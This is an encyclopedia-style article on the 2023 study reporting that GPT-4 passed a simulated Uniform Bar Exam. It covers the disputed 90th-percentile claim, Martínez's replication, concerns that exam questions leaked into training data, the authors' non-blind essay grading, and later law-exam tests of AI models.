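# The "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" study and the dispute over its 90th-percentile claim

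## The exam, the study and how its result was announced

In the March 2023 study *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and two colleagues gave OpenAI's large language model GPT-4 a simulated version of the exam that most US states use to license lawyers. A large language model is a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next; it answers a question by continuing it. The researchers reported a score of 297 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that uses the exam. OpenAI announced the result on 14 March 2023, the day it released the model, and wrote on its launch page, *GPT-4*, that the score was "around the top 10% of test takers".

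Most of the dispute concerns the 90th-percentile claim. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, reproduced the multiple-choice score but estimated that GPT-4 had outscored only about 62% of people sitting the exam for the first time. He also questioned the grading of the written answers, which carry half the points and were graded by two of the original study's authors.

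### The Uniform Bar Exam

Almost every US state requires people to pass a bar exam before they can practise law. Candidates have usually completed four years of college and three of law school, and most pay for a preparation course. About one in five still fails on the first try. Each state sets its own rules, but in the decade before the study a growing number adopted the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), which the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. The UBE takes 12 hours over two days.

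| Part | Task | Time | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multistate Bar Exam (MBE) | 200 multiple-choice questions | 6 hours | 200 |
| Multistate Essay Exam (MEE) | 6 essay questions | 3 hours | 120 |
| Multistate Performance Test (MPT) | 2 practical drafting tasks | 3 hours | 80 |

The MBE covers seven subjects, including contracts, torts and civil procedure. A typical question describes an invented dispute, including some details meant only to distract, and offers four answers. Candidates have an average of 1 minute 48 seconds per question. Only 175 of the 200 questions count, because the NCBE uses the other 25 for its own evaluation. The NCBE converts the raw score (the share of answers right) into a scaled score to adjust for differences between sittings. Katz and colleagues estimate that about 62% right corresponds to 136 scaled points, which would be enough to pass in almost every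 state if the candidate did as well on the rest of the exam.

The essays draw on a longer list of subjects. Each gives candidates a one-page story and several sub-questions, with half an hour to answer them all. In the MPT, candidates get a file of factual documents, such as interview transcripts and police reports, and a small library of statutes and cases containing all the law they need. They have 90 minutes to write something a new lawyer might write, such as a memo to a partner.

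States pass or fail candidates on their total score and generally set no minimum for any single part, so a strong multiple-choice score can make up for weak essays. In 2023 the pass marks ranged from 260 points, in Alabama, Minnesota and three other states, to 273 in Arizona. New York, Illinois and the District of Columbia required 266, and the largest group, which included Texas and Massachusetts, required 270. A total of 297 is at least 24 points above each of these marks.

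An examiner needs only the total score and the state's pass mark to decide whether someone has passed. A percentile is the share of a given group who scored lower, so calculating one requires a record of the group's score distribution, and the result depends on which group is used. No official record of this kind is public for the UBE. Martínez notes that neither the NCBE nor the state bars release UBE percentiles, and that almost all states publish pass rates instead. A UBE percentile therefore has to be estimated from other material.

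### The authors and their interests

Daniel Martin Katz was a professor at the Illinois Institute of Technology's Chicago-Kent College of Law. He and Michael Bommarito listed the same four affiliations: Chicago-Kent, Stanford's legal informatics centre CodeX, Bucerius Law School in Germany, and the company 273 Ventures. JD Supra, a site that carries legal articles, also described Bommarito as a professor at Michigan State's law school. Shang Gao worked for the legal technology company Casetext. Pablo Arredondo, Casetext's co-founder and chief innovation officer, was also a fellow at CodeX.

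Casetext stood to gain from the result through CoCounsel, an AI assistant it had launched on 1 March 2023 to search databases, review documents and draft research memos for lawyers. When GPT-4 came out, the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi reported that Casetext had confirmed CoCounsel ran on it. Above the Law's *New GPT-4 Passes All Sections Of The Uniform Bar Exam* (2023) recorded that Casetext announced the exam result in a press release the morning GPT-4 came out. Casetext wrote that the implications "go far beyond passing the bar exam".

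OpenAI was unusually involved in the study. It gave the four authors access to GPT-4 before the release. It also lent them a version of ChatGPT that could take in longer texts, because both performance tasks were too long for the public version. In the 2024 journal version, Katz and colleagues add that OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data for the test questions. In the preprint (the draft they posted before journal publication), they thank Greg Brockman and Szymon Sidor of OpenAI, who both had leading roles in building the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), released with the model, names all four authors as "our collaborators". Bucerius Law School, one of the authors' institutions, also described the work as a collaboration in an article headlined *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*.

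The study was therefore not an outside audit, though the authors openly listed their affiliations and acknowledgments in the preprint. Their interests could have affected the essay scores more than the multiple-choice scores, because essay grading leaves a good deal of room for a grader's hopes to influence the result, while a computer marked the multiple-choice answers against a key.

The authors also wrote openly that they had looked for "an exemplary challenge" to show lawyers what language models could do. The journalist Stephanie Wilkins, in *How GPT-4 Mastered the Entire Bar Exam, and Why That Matters*, quoted Katz as saying he had little interest in the exam for its own sake. He found it useful because it made a change in the technology plain to people who would otherwise have missed it.

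### The earlier test of GPT-3.5

Katz and Bommarito had tested a model on the bar exam once before. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (Bommarito and Katz, 2022), released at the end of December 2022, reported how GPT-3.5, GPT-4's weaker predecessor, did on the multiple-choice part alone. They bought a practice exam from the NCBE and gave the model the questions zero-shot, meaning without worked examples. They ran 107 sample exams in all, trying seven wordings of the request and varying settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers are.

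GPT-3.5 did best with a prompt asking it to rank its top three choices. With that prompt and the best settings, it got 50.3% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing and 68% for the average student. It reached a passing rate in two subjects, evidence and torts. In criminal law it got 35%, half the student average. The pair also trained the model further on 200 practice questions, and its performance got worse.

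Bommarito and Katz ended with a prediction that a model might well pass the exam "within the next 0-18 months". One did so in less than three months, and the Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, observed that the low end of the estimate had proved accurate. The prediction is a little less impressive than it looks, because they had already heard about the next model and wrote that they were relying partly on "anecdotal evidence related to GPT-4". In the March preprint, the authors instead said that the rate of improvement between earlier OpenAI models had suggested the forecast.

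The 50.3% figure comes from the best prompt wording and settings, while the GPT-4 study gives averages over all runs. On the newer practice exam used in March 2023, the same GPT-3.5 model averaged 45.1%, ChatGPT 49.2% and GPT-4 75.7%. Some coverage compared the old 50.3% with the new 75.7%, which made the improvement look smaller than it was.

### An accuracy, a total and a rank

Three different claims travelled together in March 2023, and they do not rest on the same evidence.

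GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice practice exam. Scoring the answers required no human judgement beyond the answer key.

"GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" calculates the total score of 297 by converting GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy into 157 MBE points, then adding 84 points for the essays and 56 for the performance tasks. Its authors graded the essays and performance tasks themselves, so 140 of the points depend on their grades. If those grades are too generous, correcting them would lower the total but not the multiple-choice accuracy.

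The "top 10%" claim ranks GPT-4's total score of 297 against the scores of other test-takers. Any error in the total carries over to the rank, and the choice of comparison group can introduce more. Even if the 297 is accurate, the percentile could still be badly misleading.

The percentile rank is also the least documented figure. In the preprint, Katz and colleagues explain it in a footnote for readers who might find UBE scores hard to interpret. They looked up the total scores in "a percentile chart from a recent exam administration", which they described as generally available online. On that chart, ChatGPT's score of 213 was below the 10th percentile and GPT-4's was "approaching the 90th percentile". They did not name the chart, the state it came from or the month of the exam.

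OpenAI's technical report lists the same result first in a table of more than thirty exams, as "298 / 400 (~90th)". The extra point probably comes from another footnote in the preprint. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" reports the average score, but that footnote mentions that the best prompt and settings would raise the total to 298 or higher. One point makes no difference to a pass. The wording changed more than the score. The preprint described the score as approaching the 90th percentile, which means it was still below it. OpenAI wrote "around the top 10%" in its abstract and then, in the introduction, that the score "falls in the top 10%", which would put it at or above the 90th percentile. The numerical gap may be tiny, but a hedged remark in a footnote had become the lead example in the abstract of a report that accompanied a product launch.

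OpenAI explained where most of its other percentiles came from. An appendix to the technical report cites score distributions or calculators for the SAT, the GRE and the Advanced Placement exams, among others. For the bar exam, it contains only the remark that collaborators at Casetext and CodeX had run the test. Martínez checked each reference and found nothing about the UBE. The only basis that OpenAI or the authors published for the bar exam percentile is therefore the preprint's footnote.

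Readers on launch day apparently could not see even the footnote. OpenAI's launch page refers to the authors' paper for further analysis, but Ambrogi, writing as the news broke, called the paper forthcoming. The authors posted it on SSRN, a website for academic drafts, on 15 March.

OpenAI probably chose the bar exam as its example because it showed the largest jump of any exam in the table. According to the company's own figures, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th. On the LSAT, the admission test for law schools, the two models scored at about the 40th and the 88th.

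### How the press reported it

Some of the first reports were careful. On launch day, Fortune (2023) kept the word "simulated" and attributed the top-10% figure to OpenAI. The legal press had more space for the story but made more mistakes.

ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* faithfully repeated the researchers' claim that the score "approaches" the 90th percentile. But it also said that GPT-4 had taken all sections of the July 2022 bar exam, when only the essays and performance tasks came from that exam. The multiple-choice questions came from an NCBE practice exam, released in 2021, that reused questions from earlier years. The difference matters because most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021, according to OpenAI, so questions first set in July 2022 are unlikely to have been in it. The older questions could have been,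 and they make up the half of the exam that a machine can mark objectively.

Katz's own university mixed the claims most thoroughly. In its press release of 15 March, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), Illinois Tech wrote that GPT-4 "scored a 75 percent on the bar exam", beat an average of 68 percent, and did well enough to land in the 90th percentile. The 75 and 68 percent are multiple-choice accuracies, but the percentile is based on the total score of 297 out of 400. A reader would hardly notice the switch, because 297 is 74% of 400. The press office did the same with the older model, writing that its 50 percent in the previous paper had put it in the 10th percentile. That paper dealt only with multiple choice, and the low percentile is based on ChatGPT's 213 points in the new paper. Further down, the release gives the correct total and explains which part of the exam the MBE is.

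In April 2023, Stanford Law School published an interview with Arredondo titled *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*. The introduction described GPT-4 as "scoring in the 90th percentile", while Arredondo said it had "approached" the 90th percentile. JD Supra made the claim without that qualification in a heading, which said that GPT-4 "didn't just pass the bar exam" but scored in the 90th percentile. By then the story had spread well beyond lawyers. The Stanford article mentions a sketch on *The Late Show* about robot lawyers advertising for slip-and-fall clients on late-night TV.

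These outlets took the rank from OpenAI or from Katz and colleagues, and most dropped a qualifying word. Reporters could not have looked the rank up in an official table. Eric Martínez, of the University of Chicago Law School and the Institute for Law & AI, made the first detailed check. He dated his paper 8 May 2023, less than two months after the launch, and posted it on SSRN ten days later. The journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* published it on 30 March 2024. "GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam" appeared online in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on 26 February 2024 and in print in the issue of 15 April. In that version, Katz and colleagues kept the title and the 297-point score and added Martínez's preprint to their references.

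## The multiple-choice test and its replication

### How the test worked

The practice exam was the MBE Complete Practice Exam, a $100 study aid that NCBE (2021) announced as its first full-length simulated MBE. Katz and colleagues could not publish the questions, but anyone who bought the exam could repeat the test.

A program sent GPT-4 one question at a time. Katz and colleagues used two prompts, which Martínez describes. In both, they told the model to answer as if it were taking the bar exam, asked it to rank its three best choices, and supplied a template for the reply. In one, they also asked for a justification and a legal authority. They tried each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and ran every combination three times, for a total of 18 complete exams, or 3,600 machine-marked answers.

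The preprint includes a sample question. A plaintiff from State A sues a defendant from State B for negligence, over an accident in State C. The plaintiff files the case in a federal court in State A. The defendant takes a week's holiday in State A every year and has no other connection with it. She receives the court papers in person at her office in State B, 50 miles from the courthouse. She files an answer denying everything. A week later she files an amended answer with a new defence, that the court lacks personal jurisdiction, meaning legal power over her. State A's law extends jurisdiction as far as the Constitution permits. Should the court dismiss the case? In shortened form, the choices are:

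- (A) No, because she gave up the defence by leaving it out of her first answer.
- (B) No, because she received the papers within 100 miles of the courthouse.
- (C) Yes, because she lacks "minimum contacts" with State A.
- (D) Yes, because nobody delivered the papers to her home.

The right answer is C. The Constitution requires some real tie between a defendant and the state, and an annual holiday unrelated to the accident is not enough. A is wrong because, although a defendant who leaves this defence out of her answer normally loses it, the federal rules give her 21 days to amend. B draws on a real 100-mile rule, but that rule applies only to certain parties added to a case later. D is wrong because delivery in person at an office is valid. A candidate therefore has to know several rules and their exceptions, and must not confuse proper delivery of the papers with the court's power over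 the person who gets them.

GPT-4 ranked C first, A second and B third, so the program marked its answer correct. If it had ranked A first and C second, the program would have marked the answer wrong. The ranking would still have counted towards a second measure, the share of questions with the right answer among the model's top two.

### Results by subject

GPT-4 scored 75.7%, more than double GPT-3's 34.2%. GPT-3, from 2020, was the first model in the series to do consistently better than guessing.

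| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-4, right answer in top two | ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Student average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts | 88.1% | 96.7% | 48.5% | 37.0% | 70% |
| Evidence | 85.2% | 91.5% | 49.8% | 45.7% | 65% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 81.1% | 84.6% | 46.3% | 49.8% | 71% |
| Real property | 79.7% | 87.9% | 67.8% | 52.9% | 65% |
| Constitutional law | 69.4% | 86.3% | 54.2% | 45.9% | 72% |
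| Torts | 64.9% | 73.6% | 43.2% | 45.7% | 71% |
| Civil procedure | 61.1% | 82.2% | 34.9% | 39.1% | 59% |
| All subjects | 75.7% | about 86% | 49.2% | 45.1% | 68% |

(The 86% is a plain average of the seven subjects, because Katz and colleagues give the top-two figures only by subject.)

In their abstract, Katz and colleagues call GPT-4's result "a 26% increase over ChatGPT". They mean percentage points, since GPT-4 scored 75.7% and ChatGPT scored 49.2%. In relative terms, GPT-4 answered 54% more questions correctly. They also mean percentage points when they say GPT-4 beat the average human by more than 7%, as the gap was 7.7 points.

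The abstract also describes GPT-4 as "beating humans in five of seven subject areas". This claim is weaker than it sounds because the human averages come from BarNow, the NCBE's online study platform. They describe people practising for the exam, who probably score lower while still studying than they would on exam day. Each subject also has only 28 or 29 questions, so one question is worth about 3.5 points, more than GPT-4's 2.1-point lead over students in civil procedure. Its leads of 18 points in contracts and 20 in evidence are much harder to attribute to chance.

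Katz and colleagues take the top-two figures as a sign that GPT-4 was good at eliminating wrong answers. It clearly was in contracts, where its second choice was right about 72% of the time when its first was wrong. But the same rate works out at only about 19% for criminal law and about 25% for torts, below the 33% expected from picking at random among the three remaining choices. Katz and colleagues mention the exception for criminal law but not the one for torts, where GPT-4 also left the right answer out of its top three about 15% of the time.

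### Martínez's replication

Martínez bought the official questions from an authorised reseller and followed the same procedure, but added two temperatures (0.25 and 0.7) and ran each combination five times instead of three. Over 50 runs, GPT-4 averaged 75.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.7% to 76.4%. The original 18 runs had averaged 75.7%.

He then fitted a regression to both sets of answers, adjusting for the difficulty of each question and subject. He found no significant difference between the two studies (p = 0.88) or between the two prompts (p = 0.74), and no significant effect of temperature. The averages for his ten combinations of prompt and temperature all fell between 75.0% and 76.6%.

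This is a very clean replication, and it rules out a lucky set of runs, a marking error, or selective reporting of the best settings as the explanation for the original score. It cannot show how GPT-4 would do on other questions. Martínez's narrow interval describes how much the score varies between runs on the same exam. If the 200 questions are treated as a random sample of possible MBE questions, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

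More exams would have narrowed that margin, and Katz and colleagues had planned to use them. They wrote in the preprint that the final results would include three simulated MBEs, but they reported only one in the published version and removed the sentence about the other two. One reason to use several exams was that GPT-3.5's best subjects differed between exams. They were evidence and torts in the December 2022 study, but its best subject on the newer exam was real property. Katz and colleagues suggest that differences in the mix or difficulty of the questions might explain the change.

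### The effect of the prompt

The two original prompts were very similar, so finding no difference between their results is weak evidence of how much wording matters. Martínez therefore tried two more extreme versions, running each five times at a temperature of 0.5.

In the bare version, he wrote only "Please answer the following question", followed by the question and choices, and GPT-4 got 70.9% right. In the other version, he used the best settings from his replication and added several example MBE questions with answers and explanations, and GPT-4 got 79.5% right. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Because the versions differed in several ways, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the worked examples and how much from the instructions and formatting.

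Martínez also converted the results to scaled scores by multiplying the number of right answers by 190/200 and looking up the result in a chart from JD Advising, a test-preparation company. GPT-4 scored about 150 with the bare prompt and about 164 with the fuller one, compared with 157 in the original study. These conversions are rougher than the accuracy figures. The NCBE warns on the sales page for its *MBE Complete Practice Exam* that results are not intended to predict raw or scaled scores on the real MBE.

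Even with the bare prompt, GPT-4 scored above the 68% student average, so careful prompting does not explain the basic result. Katz and colleagues also tested GPT-4 zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, which probably lowered its score by a few points. According to its technical report, OpenAI did include worked examples for the multiple-choice sections of the other exams it ran itself.

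### Had GPT-4 seen the questions before?

A model may reproduce a memorized answer if the test question was in its training data. The preprint's methods section does not mention this risk. In the published version, Katz and colleagues report that OpenAI checked and found none of the questions in the training data, and they cite OpenAI's technical report as evidence.

OpenAI describes the check in an appendix to that report. It removed all spaces and symbols from the exam questions and the training data, then picked three random 50-character strings from each question, each roughly ten words long. It counted a question as contaminated if any of the three strings appeared in the training data.

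This method catches exact copies but can miss reworded ones. If someone had discussed the sample question on a forum as a case about "P from State A" and "D from State B", the legal problem and the answer would be the same, but no string of 50 characters would match. It can also miss a partial copy if the three strings come from other parts of the question. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in the text can hide a match. It also did not check the much smaller dataset from the later training stage, in which human feedback shapes the model's behaviour, though it thought contamination there was unlikely.

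The report gives the bar exam a contamination rate of 0%, but a detailed table lists the exam as having 400 questions, which is actually its maximum score. The exam has 208 questions, including the essays and performance tasks. The accuracy in the same row, 74.5%, is 298 divided by 400. Whoever filled in the row evidently used the total score, so the table does not show how many questions OpenAI checked. This looks like a clerical shortcut and does not prove that OpenAI skipped the check. The method did find matches in other exams, including 39% of the LSAT questions, and GPT-4 did worse on those LSAT questions than on the rest.

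The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan criticized OpenAI's method in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil. They called it brittle because changing the names and numbers in a question would defeat it, and noted that OpenAI could have used tools that compare texts by meaning. Their strongest evidence came from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Horace He had noticed that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones. Kapoor and Narayanan then tried problems from 2021 and found a sharp break at the training cutoff, with GPT-4 regularly solving easy problems from before 5 September and none from after 12 September.

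That is good evidence that GPT-4 had memorised programming problems, but only indirect evidence about the bar exam. Kapoor and Narayanan treated the bar exam as an exception because, as a footnote explains, they inferred from the outside collaborators' involvement that the exam was new. They were wrong about the multiple-choice half, the MBE, since all 200 questions had appeared on real bar exams. Their criticism of the method therefore applies to the MBE more than they realised.

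The practice exam's release date makes it somewhat less likely that GPT-4 was trained on the questions. The NCBE released the exam on 1 December 2021, after GPT-4's main training cutoff in September. The material was behind a paywall, and the NCBE's Ken Kraus said that candidates had not seen any of it in other study aids. But OpenAI notes that the training data includes a small amount of later material. The questions also came from earlier exams, and people who sat those exams could have described them online from memory. Such descriptions would rarely match the original wording, so OpenAI's check would probably have missed them.

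Memorized questions would have changed the conclusion only if there were many of them. If GPT-4's real ability was 62%, roughly the passing level, it would have needed to know about 72 of the 200 questions by heart to reach 75.7%. Leakage on that scale seems unlikely for questions that the NCBE had kept out of its study aids. GPT-4 quite possibly remembered a handful of questions, which would have raised its score by a point or two.

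Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that memorisation comes in degrees, a broader concern that no contamination check could settle. They write that a model trained on so much text has inevitably seen questions very similar to any on an exam, and so can answer with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Martínez similarly remarks that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open. This is a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of legal skill. It is less persuasive as a complaint about the test, because human candidates also practise on old questions, and the NCBE was selling them a pack of more than 900 for $125.

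### Running the test again

The best way to settle the matter would be to give GPT-4 MBE questions written after its training, but that is now difficult because OpenAI is retiring the model. Katz and colleagues used a preliminary, pre-launch version, and in 2024 they wrote that the same model, or a very similar one, was commercially available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down the March 2023 version on 26 March 2026. It scheduled the June 2023 version, along with the general "gpt-4" name, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

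By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model as awaiting shutdown, which is consistent with the shutdown having happened in October as planned. The company says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated access to a model after its shutdown. Researchers without this access have to work from the data that Katz's team and Martínez put online.

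## The written answers and how they were graded

Essays have no answer key, so nobody could check GPT-4's 140 written points the way Martínez checked its multiple-choice score.

### How GPT-4 took the written half

Katz and colleagues used the six essay questions and two performance tasks from the July 2022 exam. They gave GPT-4 one subquestion at a time, lightly reworded into a complete sentence, along with the full story. For the performance tasks, they also moved the supervising lawyer's instructions to the end, after the case file and legal materials.

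They settled on this format after trying several, because both GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote more detailed answers when given one subquestion at a time. The authors call it a small modification, but it probably helped. GPT-4 answered each subquestion separately, while a human candidate may run short of time on the last part of an essay question. In the first performance task, GPT-4 wrote four separate pieces where a candidate would write one memo.

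Two of the authors, a tenured law professor and an attorney licensed in several jurisdictions, graded the answers on the six-point scale that most states use. A grade of four or higher generally counts as passing. For comparison, they had successful answers by real examinees, which state bars publish without scores as "representative good answers."

| Task | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | 5.0 | 3.7 |
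| Corporations | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Contracts | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| Real property | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Trusts and estates | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Civil procedure | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| **Essay average** | **4.2** | **3.0** |
| Performance task 1 (annulling a marriage) | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Performance task 2 (criminal law and legal ethics) | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| **Performance task average** | **4.2** | **2.8** |

### What separated GPT-4 from ChatGPT

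In the evidence question, prosecutors have charged a man with attempted murder over what they say was a gang dispute. The defence objects to three pieces of evidence: a detective's expert testimony about gangs, a photograph of the defendant's tattoo together with a former gang leader's explanation of it, and the victim's testimony that an argument in the gang led to the shooting. Candidates have to say how the judge should rule on each objection and why.

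GPT-4 and ChatGPT both wrote that the judge should reject all three objections, so the difference in their grades came from the reasoning. GPT-4 listed all four conditions that Federal Rule of Evidence 702 sets for expert testimony and applied them to the detective's career. ChatGPT left out the condition that the expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, and it discussed a separate rule on unfair prejudice that was outside the scope of that subquestion. The prejudice rule did matter for the tattoo, and GPT-4 discussed it there, but ChatGPT wrote about the rules on lay and expert opinion instead.

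The answers, printed in the preprint's appendix, contain another difference that Katz and colleagues do not discuss. ChatGPT wrote that the detective had identified the defendant as a gang member from his tattoo. In the question, the detective only describes the gang's tattoos in general, and the former gang leader identifies the defendant.

The first performance task shows a similar gap between GPT-4 and ChatGPT. In the fictional states of Columbia and Franklin, a client remarried in Columbia, moved to Franklin, and then learned that his first wife was still alive. GPT-4 correctly concluded that Columbia law would probably govern the annulment, and that a Franklin court could annul the marriage but could not divide the couple's house in Columbia. ChatGPT got both points wrong. Katz and colleagues had expected these tasks to be harder for GPT-4 than the essays, because candidates must set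 aside the real law they know and use only the materials supplied. They were somewhat surprised by how well it did.

GPT-4 made its worst mistakes in three essay subquestions:

- It had trouble working out who should receive the assets of a trust, set up in a will, that had turned out to be invalid.
- It misread a civil procedure question about whether a federal court could still hear a dispute between citizens of different states after another necessary party joined the case.
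- It misclassified a future right to property and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, which limits how long an owner can control what happens to property.

Katz and colleagues point out that many law students struggle with the same topics, especially the last one. That is true, and few people who pass the bar write six flawless essays. But these examples support the claim that GPT-4 wrote better answers than ChatGPT more strongly than they support any exact grade. A reader can see that GPT-4's answer covers the rule and ChatGPT's does not, but whether GPT-4's answer deserves a 4 or a 5 depends on the grading standard.

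### From grades to points

The authors do not spell out how they turned grades into points, but their figures fit a simple proportion:

- Essays: 4.2/6 × 120 = 84 points
- Performance tasks: 4.2/6 × 80 = 56 points
- Total with the multiple-choice score: 157 + 84 + 56 = 297 points

The same arithmetic gives ChatGPT's 60 and 37 points. Rounding raised GPT-4's score slightly, because its two performance tasks average 4.15, which would be worth about 55 points without rounding.

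Real examiners do not convert grades this way. In Colorado, which uses the UBE, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel explains that the NCBE scales the raw written grades to the MBE. Susan Case (2020), a former NCBE director of testing, describes the procedure. The scaled written scores must have the same mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) as the MBE scores of the same group of candidates. In her made-up example, candidates write ten essays, each graded from 1 to 6. Their total grades have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 5.2, while their MBE scores have a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 15. The conversion is then:

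scaled score = 140 + 15 × (total grade − 40) / 5.2

An average grade of 4.2 gives a total of 42, which converts to about 146 points. The proportional method gives a lower score here, 140. But if the other candidates had averaged 45 with the same spread, the same 42 would convert to about 131.

The proportional method is therefore not necessarily generous, but a 4.2 has no fixed value in points until examiners know how everyone else did. The raw grade is also relative, because a 6 on a six-point scale means an excellent answer compared with the others in that jurisdiction, as Judith Gundersen (2015), the NCBE's director of test operations, explains. Katz and colleagues had only a few successful answers with unknown scores for comparison.

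### The objections to the grading

Martínez objects that the graders had no official rubric. The NCBE gives real graders detailed guidelines and a sheet listing the issues each question raises. Katz and colleagues relied on the representative good answers, which Maryland's bar examiners describe as neither average passing answers nor necessarily perfect ones. An essay almost as good as one of these might deserve a 4 or a 5, and nobody can tell which without knowing the score the representative answer received. Katz and colleagues could probably have got closer to the official standard, since Gundersen says the NCBE includes its grading materials in its study aids.

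The two graders also reported no training in bar exam grading. Actual bar exam graders calibrate before they start. They each grade the same set of ten or more papers, compare results, settle their differences and repeat the process until they agree. Calibration matters because, as Case notes, an average essay gets a lower grade among excellent essays than among poor ones. The graders in this study saw GPT-4's answers alongside ChatGPT's much weaker ones, which could have raised GPT-4's grades, and the representative good answers, which could have lowered them.

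Martínez's most serious objection is that the grading was not initially blind. The graders knew they were reading a model's work, and they had chosen the exam to show what such models could do. Even if they graded honestly, this could have raised the scores by half a grade.

He also points out, as an indirect reason for doubt, that by OpenAI's own figures GPT-4's percentile was no higher than GPT-3.5's on three other exams that involve writing: two Advanced Placement English exams and the writing section of the GRE. This is weak evidence about legal essays, where knowledge of rules matters far more than it does on those exams.

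Katz and colleagues answered some of these points in advance and others in the published version. The two versions differ in several places:

| | Preprint, March 2023 | Published version, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status of the grades | "preliminary" | no such label |
| What other lawyers and academics received | "blinded samples" | "selected samples" |
| How those peers graded | "independently", matching or exceeding the authors' grades | matching or exceeding the authors' grades |
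| The authors' standard | not described | "somewhat conservative", with each score debated |
| The NCBE's process | not discussed | the authors could not replicate it |

The authors did not describe the peer check well enough for it to be reassuring. They do not say in either version of the paper how many peers took part, how many answers the peers read or who picked the samples. The change from "blinded" to "selected" makes it harder to know what the peers were told. In the revision, the authors described the original grading more frankly but did not change any grade in the tables.

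The authors' best reply is that they put all the answers online, with their grades for each subquestion, and invited readers to judge for themselves. Although OpenAI has retired GPT-4, trained bar graders could still mix its published essays with human ones and grade the whole set blind.

### Whether the pass survives

With 157 points from the MBE, GPT-4 needed 113 of the 200 written points to reach 270, the most common pass mark. Under the authors' conversion, that is an average grade of about 3.4. They gave its answers an average of 4.2, so GPT-4 would have missed 270 only if their grades were too high by more than about 0.8 on average. The required average ranges from 3.1 in the states that accept 260 points to 3.5 in Arizona. If GPT-4 had scored only 150 on the MBE, as it did with Martínez's bare prompt, it would have needed an average of about 3.6 to reach 270.

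The written half still affected whether GPT-4 passed. If its written answers had earned 97 points, as ChatGPT's did, its total would have been 254, and it would have failed in every UBE state.

An overestimate of 0.8 is large, though graders can disagree by more than that on a single answer. Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *LEXAM*, had three legal experts grade 50 law exam answers blind, on a scale from 0 to 10. The experts differed by an average of 1.95 points, or about 1.2 on a six-point scale. Chance disagreements of that size would largely cancel out over eight tasks, leaving a typical difference of perhaps 0.4. Leniency shared by both graders would not cancel out, so it is the more plausible reason to doubt the pass.

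Scaling would not easily turn GPT-4's pass into a fail either. With the spread in Case's example, a 4.2 would scale to less than 113 points only if the average human candidate had earned more than 5.1 out of 6. Martínez also accepts the general conclusion, writing that the essay scores would have to be "wildly inaccurate" to undermine it. GPT-4 very probably did well enough to pass, but the figure of 297 is much less certain because an error of half a grade would move it by about 17 points.

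### Blind grading of AI answers

Before GPT-4 came out, law professors Choi, Hickman and colleagues had ChatGPT answer four exams at the University of Minnesota and graded its answers blind, along with their students' (*ChatGPT Goes to Law School*, 2023). It averaged a C+, a low pass. Its grades ranged from a B in constitutional law to a C- in torts and tax, according to Above the Law's *It Turns Out ChatGPT Wouldn't Be The Best Law Student* (2023). Katz and colleagues cite the Minnesota study in their preprint but did not use its method.

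Andrew Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested GPT-4 on law school exams in 2023, and its grades ranged from C- in criminal law to B in tax. Martínez cites this result as below average. A candidate with such grades could still pass the bar, because it tests for minimum competence and does not rank candidates against classmates.

Later models did far better. In spring 2025, Blair-Stanek and colleagues at the University of Maryland gave their final exams to OpenAI's o3 and graded it on the same curve as their students. They report in TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) that it earned three A+s and that its lowest grade was a B. Its administrative law answers did not reflect the Supreme Court's overruling of a central precedent, because the decision was missing from its training data. The professors acknowledged that the grading was not truly blind, and for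 the next round they planned to have the registrar paste the AI's answers into the normal exam software, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

They repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-5.5, which got two A+s, five grades in the A range and a B+. In their summary in TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026), they conclude that GPT-5.5 was not noticeably better than o3, but warn that about eight exams is a small sample. They do not say there whether they carried out the plan for blind grading.

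Fan and colleagues dealt with the lack of a rubric differently. They collected 340 law exams from the University of Zurich with 2,841 open questions, each with a reference answer and guidance on the expected reasoning. Three AI models grade each answer, and the lowest grade counts. The human experts had graded 50 answers. About 70% of the time, the lowest AI grade was closer to the average of two experts' grades than the third expert's grade was. GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, with 70.2 out of 100, compared with 56.9 for GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4.

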